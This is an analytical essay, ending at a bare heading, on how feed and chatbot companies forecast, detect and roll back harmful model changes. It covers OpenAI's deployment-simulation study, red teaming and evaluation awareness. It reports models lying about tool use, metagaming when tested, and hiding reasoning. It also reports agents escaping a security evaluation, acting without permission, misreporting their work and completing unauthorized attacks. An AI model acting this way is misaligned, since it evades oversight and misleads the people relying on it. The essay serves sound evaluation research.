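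How likely the whole process is depends on how users choose. The researchers describe the gap between Democrats and Republicans in choosing a model as

gap = tanh(αd)

Here α is how strongly users respond to a model's politics, and d is half the difference in political distance between the two models and the user, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment's first task produced a gap of 10.3 percentage points, which implies an α of about 1.03 if d was 0.10, or about 2.07 if d was 0.05. The same choices could therefore come from people who react strongly to small differences or mildly to larger ones. When the researchers simulated a market of 5,000 users and four models, some plausible values made the models drift apart and others did not.

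The models were choosing between options in opinion surveys, so a reader who checked only one copy's answers might find them all reasonable. The drift appears only when someone asks both copies the same questions. Anyone with access to two commercial chatbots can make this kind of comparison, which is much easier than running the experiment on X. The comparison becomes harder if a chatbot adapts to each user's politics. When the researchers trained Mistral on feedback labeled with the user's party, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of questions, although Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%.

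Chatbots could also make people more alike, as in the mathematical model of lock-in described earlier. Qiu and colleagues looked for this in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. They found that the ideas in users' messages suddenly became less diverse after some GPT releases and stayed that way, but in other cases diversity increased. Their evidence fits the lock-in hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or prompt people to use the chatbot for different tasks. Reading individual conversations would not distinguish between these explanations.

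### When language models run the feed

The contrast between readable chatbots and unreadable feeds is becoming less sharp, because language models can now judge posts and take written instructions from users. The system that Carroll and colleagues built lets someone ask for "respectful posts with a different perspective than mine," for example. It adds one more term to the usual ranking score:

new score = old score + w × (predicted fit with the request)

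A language model judges fit, but asking it about every item for every user would be too slow. So the researchers had it judge 220,000 examples and trained a smaller, faster system to imitate it. In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and their engagement did not fall.

A request like this gives a feed a written standard that its user can check, which feeds have usually lacked. If someone asks for no war films and gets three, they can show the failure with a screenshot. But the old score remains in the formula, and the user can't see how much weight it has. Users also can't request protection from an effect they haven't noticed. The X users whose opinions shifted probably wouldn't have thought to ask for a feed that didn't affect their view of the Trump investigations.

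### Which faults readers can find

| Fault | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Slurs, absurd praise, false claims | One answer and a written standard |
| Verbal tics, excessive warmth, frequent hedging | Word counts or graders applied to many answers |
| Flattery that depends on who is asking | The same question under many user profiles |
| Political drift between chatbots | The same questions put to each model over several years |
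| Dependence and poorer judgment | A trial that follows people for weeks or months |
| Loss of diversity across a population | Long-term data, with no obvious comparison group |

Readable outputs give developers an advantage with the faults in the first four rows, which include most of the incidents that made headlines in 2025. For the faults in the last two, a chatbot's developer is in much the same position as a feed's owner, with a record of everything the system did but not of what happened to people afterward.

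Developers could find out whether text predicts these slower harms by keeping a random group of users on the old version for six to twelve months after each major update. Feed companies already run comparisons of this length. The developer would record graders' scores for both versions before release, then survey both groups about loneliness, dependence and the decisions they had made with the chatbot's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, about the size of the small emotional cost of personal conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial, each group would need about

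2 × (2.8 / 0.06)² ≈ 4,400 people

That is expensive for a university, but it involves only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. After about ten updates, the developer could see whether the versions that scored worse before release had also been worse for people. If so, graders could give early warning of harms that nobody can see in a single answer. Otherwise, developers would need long trials as much as feed owners do.

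Such trials would not detect changes that affect everyone, since people on the old version also talk to people on the new one. Törnberg and colleagues propose a different, cheaper test for the political spiral. People would choose between the copies trained on Democratic and Republican feedback without knowing which was which. If they did not prefer the copy trained on their own side's feedback, feedback alone would be unlikely to start the spiral.

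## Testing before release: recommender metrics and language-model evaluations

Long trials show how a new version has already affected its users. To prevent a bad effect, the owner has to predict it before release, when the main evidence is what users did with the previous version. That evidence has gaps, which are easiest to see in feeds.

### What a feed's logs leave out

Offline tests use stored records of what users did, and one common measure is precision at k, the share of the top k posts that the user clicked:

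precision at k = clicked posts among the top k / k

Suppose the old feed showed someone posts A, B and C, and she clicked A and C, so the old ranking's precision at 3 is 2/3. A new model would have shown her F, A and G. The log records her click on A but nothing about F or G, because she never saw them, so the new model scores 1/3. If she would have clicked all three, its true score is 3/3, and the offline test has ranked the better model below the old one.

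The error favors models that resemble the old one, because they score well on clicks that the old model's recommendations produced. This helps explain the weak or missing correlation between offline and live results, which *Recommender Systems* calls an open challenge.

Engineers can partly correct for the gap if the old system chose among posts at random and recorded the odds. They then count a click more heavily if the new system would show that post more often than the old one did. This is called inverse propensity scoring, and it is a form of counterfactual estimation, because it estimates what would have happened under a ranking that nobody used:

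estimated click rate = (1/n) Σ (new probability / old probability) × click

Here n is the number of visits, and "click" is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. Suppose one slot held a news story in 800 of 1,000 visits and a cooking video in the other 200. The story got 80 clicks and the video 40, so the slot's click rate was 12%. The new system would show the story 20% of the time and the video 80% of the time. Each click on the story now counts as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each click on the video as 0.8/0.2 = 4:

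(80 × 0.25 + 40 × 4) / 1,000 = 18%

The formula fails for a post the old system never showed, because it would divide by zero. If the old system showed a post once in 1,000 visits, a single click on it can count as nearly 1,000 clicks, which makes the estimate very unstable. Evaluating whole feeds is harder still. With 500 candidates, there are more than 10²⁶ ways to fill the first ten places, so the log will almost never contain the exact order the new system would choose. Engineers have to simplify, for example by assuming that a click on one post doesn't depend on the posts around it.

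### Live tests and holdouts

An A/B test avoids these problems because real users see the new ranking, but it usually ends too soon to measure lasting effects. Suppose a new ranking raises visits by 2% at first, but annoys people enough that this effect falls by 0.1 percentage points every week. After two weeks, the team measures a gain of 1.8% and launches the ranking. After a year, visits are 3.2% lower than they would have been under the old one.

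Cunningham and colleagues describe long holdbacks, also called holdout experiments, which can catch this because they keep a small random group of users on the old version after everyone else has moved. They are the best method feed owners have for measuring slow effects on individual users, although Facebook's experiment with quality terms suggests that even a year can be too short.

Like long trials of chatbots, holdouts miss effects that reach both groups. People kept on Facebook's 2017 ranking would still have seen the angrier posts that political parties were writing for everyone else. A holdout's results also arrive after launch, so they can only improve later forecasts, for example by showing which metrics tend to give similar results after two weeks and after a year.

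### How developers test a language model

Chatbot developers can avoid part of the problem with logs. They can give a new model a message that a user once sent to the old one and read the new answer. They can see that the answer contains a slur or an invented source without knowing how the user would react.

The basic tool is a behavior evaluation, a stored set of prompts with a grader that checks the answers for a particular fault. Developers often choose difficult prompts because their models already do well on easier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company built its main safety set around conversations that existing models had not handled well, and that error rates on that set do not represent average use. Such a set can show that one model is safer than another on hard cases, but not how often either will fail in average use.

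Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI now does much of this with automated attackers, including one called GPT-Red. The company took half the prompts in its stored tests of GPT-6 Astra from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to check that the model hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks. In other tests, attackers read each answer and adapted their next message, and the model succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is a demanding standard, because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. These tests measure what a determined attacker could achieve, but how often it happens in practice depends on how many people try.

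Automated audits search more broadly. Anthropic's tool, Petri, invents multi-turn conversations to probe for serious faults such as deception or undermining oversight. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared Petri with a much simpler method, in which 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 real prompts from WildChat and GPT-5.4 was used to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

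Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. If the second is right, a good Petri score is weaker evidence that a model will avoid rare disasters than Petri's scenarios suggest. The comparison also used an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI's models, although a different OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking.

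All these methods need a trained model. Forecasts from training data, such as those Li, Ye and their colleagues tested, can be made earlier, but they still give only a rough estimate of how large an effect will be. Developers may find them most useful for choosing which faults to look for once the model exists.

### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

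1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in place of the old model's.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have graders count each listed kind of misbehavior, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

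The researchers cite earlier work on counterfactual changes to deployed systems, including a 2013 paper on online advertising by Léon Bottou and colleagues, so the method developed from the same kind of problem that feed engineers face.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. They involved four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all in the versions that reason before answering. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, the Codex programming tool and conversations with attached files. Of its 20 categories of misbehavior, 11 concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment and self-harm, and 9 mostly concerned dishonest or evasive behavior, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

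The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's existing tests with challenging prompts, which covered nine of the 20 categories. The second assumed that each rate would be the same as under the previous model.

### How good the forecasts were

The best-known result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). The 13 cases are the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, in the categories that the challenging prompts covered. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these percentages but not the comparison with the previous model's rates.

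The difference between 92% and 54% rests on five cases. Three of them concerned extremist content, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures in any model and therefore predicted no change. Such content was also so rare that GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 replies corresponds to about four replies in the researchers' sample. Nine of the 13 cases came from earlier releases that the researchers analyzed afterward. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and across all 27 possible comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

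Against the assumption of no change, the simulation showed no overall advantage. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual result:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies checked after release, K is the number of those that had the fault, and a lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p-value 0.66). The study therefore doesn't support the claim that simulation forecasts better, but 20 categories are too few to rule it out.

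The average hides some very good and some very bad forecasts. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting false information as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
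| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Lies about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7, but the actual rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replay did not reproduce the real rates, as a perfect simulation would have, probably because it ran the model through different software from the live product. The researchers estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live environment. They have since fixed the software, so later forecasts should be clearly better if this explanation is right.

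Direction was easier to predict than the rate itself, partly because the researchers inferred it by comparing two simulations, so a constant bias canceled out. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both forecasts were much too low, but a team that looked only at the change would have correctly expected it to be small.

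The share-predicted formula given earlier, applied to the logarithms of the 20 published rates, gives about −0.3, where zero is the score for assuming no change. Using logarithms makes a doubling count the same at any rate. Without calculator hacking, the score is about +0.4. That is respectable, but it depends on leaving out a forecast after learning that it was bad, which a developer can't do.

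OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a more favorable figure, a median error of 1.5-fold. A fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish common faults from rare ones, but many of the changes from one model to the next were smaller than 1.5-fold.

The researchers filed their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and an improved set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. The first set did not significantly beat either simpler method (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against the challenging prompts). The final comparison with the challenging prompts gave p = 0.047, but the researchers had corrected errors after seeing the results, so they don't treat it as confirmation. They had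 also mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for false information as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The company published all of this, including the corrections that weakened its case.

### What a fixed list and a single reply can miss

Sycophancy was not among the 20 categories, although the GPT-4o episode had happened a year earlier. The closest were emotional reliance, which covers encouraging harmful dependency, and mental health, which covers reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The simulation forecast rates slightly below GPT-5.2's for both, but the actual rates rose, to 32.1 per 100,000 replies for emotional reliance (forecast 10.6) and 5.2 for mental health (forecast 3.1). So the method did poorly on the faults most like the sycophancy that OpenAI had missed in 2025.

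Replaying conversations would probably have exposed the April 2025 update if OpenAI had included sycophancy in the list, because the flattery was obvious in single replies. Otherwise, detection would have depended on the automated search for new kinds of misbehavior. The evidence for that search is one success in a retrospective test. Williams and colleagues report that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

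A search of a sample of GPT-5.4's replies found no new kind of misalignment more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies. But this result assumes the search detects any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A search that classified flattery as politeness would miss the flattery however often it occurred.

The method also tests only the next reply. The earlier messages in each conversation were written to the old model, and nobody knows how the person would have answered the new one. If a warmer model leads people to confide more, the replayed conversations won't show it. The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. However, their graders looked for faults only in the last reply, so the study provides little evidence about harms that build up over a conversation, let alone over months.

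The method can also miss rare faults. According to OpenAI, it can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million replies would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but a large service could still produce it every day.

Agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, are the hardest systems to test. A developer can't safely replay a task by giving an unreleased model real tools, because the model might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. This happened in a different kind of test in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

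Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. At first, a judge model picked the imitation as the real task in only 11.6% of comparisons. They then gave the second model the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

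### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the results look too good. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

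Suppose a model lies in 2% of real conversations, but in only 0.2% of those it takes for tests. If it recognizes 99% of a developer's tests, the measured rate will be

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.22%

That is about a ninth of the true rate. If it recognizes only 5% of the tests, the measured rate will be about 1.9%.

Replaying real conversations can produce tests that a model rarely recognizes as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional evaluations. The giveaways included exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

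Because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, which means reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional tests, depending on the type of test. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect it is being tested even in real use.

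This is the study's clearest advantage over conventional tests, but newer models may be harder to assess. According to OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If that reasoning doesn't mention a test, researchers can therefore be less confident that the model hasn't recognized one. A few days after publishing the report, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

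Recommender platforms don't have this problem with their live tests, because people in an A/B test are actually using the feed. Chatbot developers can also run A/B tests, but by then the new version is already answering real users.

### The launch that OpenAI canceled

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. It also sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor.

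The model had improved in other ways. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted limits. The company therefore gave up an improvement that customers would have noticed.

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had promised to block launches over deception or unreliability even when other results looked good. Until this cancellation, outsiders had little evidence of how managers would weigh such results. At Facebook in 2020, by contrast, Zuckerberg would not launch a broader repair if tests showed that it reduced engagement too much. But the cancellation is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to block a launch than of its skill at steering models. It came soon after several security incidents, when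 releasing another unreliable agent would have been unusually embarrassing, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market.

Nobody can check whether the tests were right, either, because OpenAI didn't release the model, so there is no record of its faults in public use to compare with the predicted ones. A cancellation can therefore look like a success even when the tests were too pessimistic. A feed's log has a similar gap, since it has no clicks on posts that nobody saw.

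OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them after a brief pause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Leaving out known obstacles resembles one of the reasons OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1. Scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test would show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or accepted a smaller version of it.

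Different tests can also give conflicting impressions of the same model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra completed unauthorized attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

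Both results could be correct. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards and counted completed attacks, so greater skill alone could have raised the count. It also said that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have affected some of its behavior. But someone who saw only one result would have formed a very different opinion of the model from someone who saw only the other.

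### What published forecasts could settle

Feed and chatbot owners can forecast similar kinds of effect, and have trouble with similar ones.

| Effect | Feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Users' immediate reactions | A/B test of a week or two | A/B test |
| A known fault in single posts or replies | Re-rank old visits and count flagged posts | Replay old conversations and count flagged replies |
| A fault that nobody has listed | No reliable method | Automated search, with one known success |
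| Slow effects on individual users | Holdouts, but only after release | Long trials, but only after release |
| Changes in how people use or exploit the system | Little ability to forecast | Little ability to forecast |

The second row shows a chatbot developer's main advantage, which is smaller than it first appears. A feed owner with a good classifier can also count how many harmful posts a new ranking would have shown yesterday. But it can't count the posts that people will write to suit the new ranking, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer can test them before release. As chatbots take on longer tasks and remember more about their users, testing single replies will reveal less about what a new version does.

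Five or six sets of forecasts with the same categories could show a trend, but OpenAI has filed only one. The safety report on GPT-6 Astra already contains something close to a forecast. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI could now report how many such flags Astra has received in real use.

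Outsiders can make some of these forecasts themselves. Using old WildChat conversations instead of OpenAI's private data raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, so an independent group could check a company's claims about ordinary chats. It would have much more trouble checking claims about agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents' work.

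Dated forecasts would also help show whether a company failed to foresee a problem or foresaw it and launched anyway. If a company had predicted before launch that emotional reliance would triple, it could not later call the increase a surprise. This gives companies a reason to keep unflattering forecasts private, or not to make them. If a company had forecast no increase and a large one followed, that would be evidence that its methods had failed. This happened with GPT-5.4's emotional reliance rate, and outsiders know about it only because OpenAI published the forecast along with the result.

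## Staged rollouts and the speed of reversal

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were close for some faults and badly wrong for others. A company whose forecast was wrong can still limit the harm by releasing the change to a few users first, or by restoring the old version once the fault appears. The argument that chatbot developers control their systems better than recommender platforms did depends heavily on how quickly those developers have restored old versions.

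### How long corrections took

The table covers Facebook's two best-documented failures and ten chatbot faults. Each total is the time from when a change reached users until its effect was gone, including the time the company took to notice the problem. Times of day are in Pacific time.

| Fault | Change | First known warning | First mitigation | Full correction | Total | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
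| Facebook's 2018 ranking (political effects) | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | Spring 2020 | Unknown; wider repair July 19, 2022 | At least 4½ years | Users, in Facebook's surveys |
| Facebook's demotion fault | 2019, with no noticeable effect until October 2021 | October 2021 | Unknown | March 11, 2022 | 131 to 161 days from first effect | Facebook's engineers |
| GPT-4o update | April 24–25, 2025 | Before launch | April 27 | April 29 | 5 days | OpenAI's expert testers |
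| Grok, "white genocide" | May 14, 2025, 3:15 a.m. | May 14, hour unknown | May 14, hour unknown | Probably May 14 | A few hours | X users |
| Grok, "MechaHitler" | July 7, 2025, 11 p.m. | Soon afterward, hour unknown | July 8, 3:13 p.m. | By July 11 | 16 hours to shutdown, up to 4 days to repair | X users |
| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | Mid-March 2026 | Unknown | At least 5 months | Users and a safety researcher |
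| Claude, routing | August 5, 2025 | Early August | September 4 | September 18 | 44 days | Users |
| Claude, stray characters | August 25, 2025 | Unknown | September 2 | September 2 | 8 days | Unknown |
| Claude, dropped tokens | August 25 or 26, 2025 | Unknown | September 4 | September 12 or later | At least 17 days | Anthropic for one model, users for another |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | Soon afterward, date unknown | Unknown | April 7 | 34 days | Users |
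| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Unknown | April 10 | April 10 | 15 days | Users |
| Claude Code, length limit | April 16, 2026 | Unknown | April 20 | April 20 | 4 days | Anthropic, in a test |

The ten chatbot faults lasted a median of about 12 days, counting those with no known end at their minimum duration. That is far shorter than either Facebook case, but six of the ten come from two Anthropic post-mortems. The range is also wide, and the goblin fault lasted about as long as Facebook's demotion fault.

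Several dates depend on what counts as a correction. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic listed the routing fault as resolved in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and gave September 4 as the fault's last day. According to the post-mortem that Anthropic published eight days later, the company began deploying the fix on September 4 but did not finish on its own platform until September 16, or on Amazon's cloud service until September 18. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) reports that Facebook's demotion fault took six months to fix, although the known dates allow at most 161 days.

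It is also unclear when Grok's May incident ended. The Decoder reported that the replies about South Africa stopped after a few hours, but that Grok later questioned the Holocaust death toll and xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible. If it was, the correction took longer than the table shows.

To correct a fault, a company has to notice it, find the change responsible, decide to act and deliver the repair. OpenAI took three days to notice the GPT-4o problem and about one day to restore the old model, which it could do before finding the cause. Finding the cause was the slow step in fixing Facebook's demotion fault. With the 2018 ranking, much of the delay after 2020 came from deciding to act.

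Anthropic also spent most of the 34 days in its case deciding whether to reverse the change, which had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level. When users complained, Anthropic first tried to keep the lower default and make the setting easier to find, with notices at startup and a new selector, but most users stayed on the default.

### How a rollback works

Engineers roll back a ranking system by restoring the old weights and, if necessary, the old prediction models. The servers use them the next time someone opens the app. The feed may still differ from the one users had before, because a model that retrains continuously, as Twitter's main ranker did, will have learned from clicks on posts the withdrawn ranking chose. The engineers then have to restore a copy of the model saved before the change or wait for the model to relearn.

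A developer can restore an earlier prompt with one edit, and the chatbot receives it with the next message. But a conversation already in progress still contains the replies written under the faulty prompt, and the model reads them before writing another. Someone the chatbot had flattered for an hour might have to start a new chat to get the full benefit of the fix.

Developers also use prompts to patch faults they can't quickly remove from a model. The programmer Drew Breunig found many such "hotfixes" in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt, according to Platformer. OpenAI's instruction about goblins was another. Users found it in Codex soon after GPT-5.5 came out, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. A hotfix has to stay until the company trains a model that doesn't need it.

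Going back to an older model takes more work, because the developer has to load a saved copy of the network onto its servers and redirect users' messages to it. Anthropic's models are so large that each copy runs across tens of expensive chips or more.

OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in order to keep the service stable. It does not describe the steps, but a hypothetical example shows how a faster rollback could overload the servers. Suppose a company's servers are running at 80% of capacity. If engineers take a tenth of them offline to load the old model, the rest must run at 80/90, or 89%. If they take a quarter offline, the rest would need to run at 80/75, or 107%, and some users would get no answer. Switching a tenth of the servers at a time over a day would leave 2.4 hours for each batch, including time to check that the old model works with anything else that has changed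 since it was replaced.

Developers can roll back a change without understanding the fault, but they have to know which change to undo. When complaints about Claude spiked on August 29, 2025, Anthropic's staff did not connect them to a routine change made that day in how the company distributed traffic. The company removed the code behind the dropped tokens from one model at a time: from Haiku 3.5 on September 4, from Opus 3 on September 12 after reading users' reports, and then from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault there.

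The deleted-reasoning bug of 2026 was also hard to trace, in this case because two unrelated experiments interfered with the engineers' attempts to reproduce it. One of them suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Even when an old version is available, it has to be worth going back to. When OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o, users lost only a few days of improvements. Returning to a model from before the goblins would have meant losing everything that several newer models did better, which was far too much to give up to remove a verbal tic. OpenAI therefore reversed the GPT-4o update quickly but took longer to remove the goblins, even though it had much the same tools for both.

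### What a staged rollout can catch

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to perhaps 1% of users, watches for trouble, and expands the release only if the results look acceptable. This works well for catching crashes, long delays and other faults that appear quickly in the company's measurements.

OpenAI released the April 2025 update in stages, but it reached everyone in about a day, and the company took three days to see the problem. Most of the monitoring therefore took place after every user already had the update. If OpenAI had kept the update at 5% of users for those three days, about one-twentieth as many people would have received it.

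But OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the fault. Its small A/B test was already a first stage, and it had favored the update. Public mockery helped expose the sycophancy, and a rollout to one-twentieth of the users would have drawn less of that mockery. A slower rollout would have helped only if OpenAI had also looked at evidence other than ratings and usage.

Anthropic normally deploys changes to small "canary" groups first. These groups did not stop the faults of 2025, and one reason may be that small groups produce too few complaints to reveal a rare fault. The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of answers, and a tenth of the misrouted answers draw an extra complaint. The complaint rate would then rise to only 2.08%, and a canary group would need to receive about 120,000 answers before that rise was twice its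 standard error.

Timing also made the routing error harder to detect. It became serious only on August 29, more than three weeks after it began, when a traffic change sent more requests to the wrong servers. A canary test on August 5 could not have shown the effect of that later change. Users whose requests reached a wrong server were likely to be sent back to it, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others had no problems. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the incident had at least one message misrouted.

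After its 2026 faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change waits at one stage before going further, for any change that could make Claude less intelligent in exchange for something else. This suits the lower reasoning default, where Anthropic knew about the trade-off, but it suits the deleted-reasoning bug less well, because the company thought it was shipping a harmless efficiency improvement. If staff choose in advance which changes to release slowly, they will miss some of the faults they failed to foresee. Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of tests on every edit to Claude Code's prompt, which doesn't require anyone to suspect a problem first.

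A staged rollout would offer less protection on X, because Grok's replies there are public. If a faulty version produced only 1% of them, there would be fewer bad replies, but millions of people could still read each one. In a July 2025 letter, US legislators asked xAI what tests it completes before deploying an update to the public, and whether it had followed a different process in May (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

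### Does speed show control?

Recommender platforms have also reversed changes quickly when users complained. In June 2022 Instagram started testing a feed that filled the screen with one photo or video at a time, according to Engadget's *The Morning After*. On July 25, Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian reposted a meme asking the company to "Make Instagram Instagram again." Three days later Instagram announced that it would phase out the test over the next one to two weeks and temporarily recommend fewer posts from accounts that users did not follow.

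Instagram had given the new design to only a small percentage of users. In Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*, Adam Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, said that people were frustrated and that "the usage data isn't great." Instagram therefore learned that the change was unpopular during a limited test, whereas OpenAI's update went to all its users.

Users had also complained about the growing amount of video, but Mosseri kept it because people were watching and sharing more video. The cut in recommendations did not last. The day before the cut, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would double the share of AI-recommended content by the end of 2023, Fortune (2022) reported. By early 2024, recommendations made up about 30% of posts in Facebook's feed, twice the share of a couple of years earlier, and more than half of what people saw on Instagram, according to Meta (2024).

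Instagram withdrew the design that users disliked and that performed poorly in its own data, but it went on with changes that only users objected to. Facebook's 2018 ranking change was harder for the company to reverse because comments and daily use had improved. OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing the April update even though users had rated it well in the A/B test. Zuckerberg, by contrast, was not prepared in 2020 to make a repair if it reduced interaction too much. But OpenAI gave up only a few days' progress, and keeping a chatbot that people were ridiculing would also have harmed the company.

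The speed of a reversal is also weak evidence of how well a company detects faults. Users noticed the fault first in five of the ten chatbot cases. In July 2025, xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government. A company that relies on users to find faults can respond quickly to an obvious one but miss a subtle one.

The table probably leaves out many such faults. If a developer has 20 faults, fixes ten within a week and never notices the rest, its published record will show ten faults and an average correction time of under a week. Facebook's record has the same gap, though Haugen's documents revealed some slow cases that the company had not published. Outsiders have no comparable collection of internal documents from a chatbot developer.

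### What a rollback cannot undo

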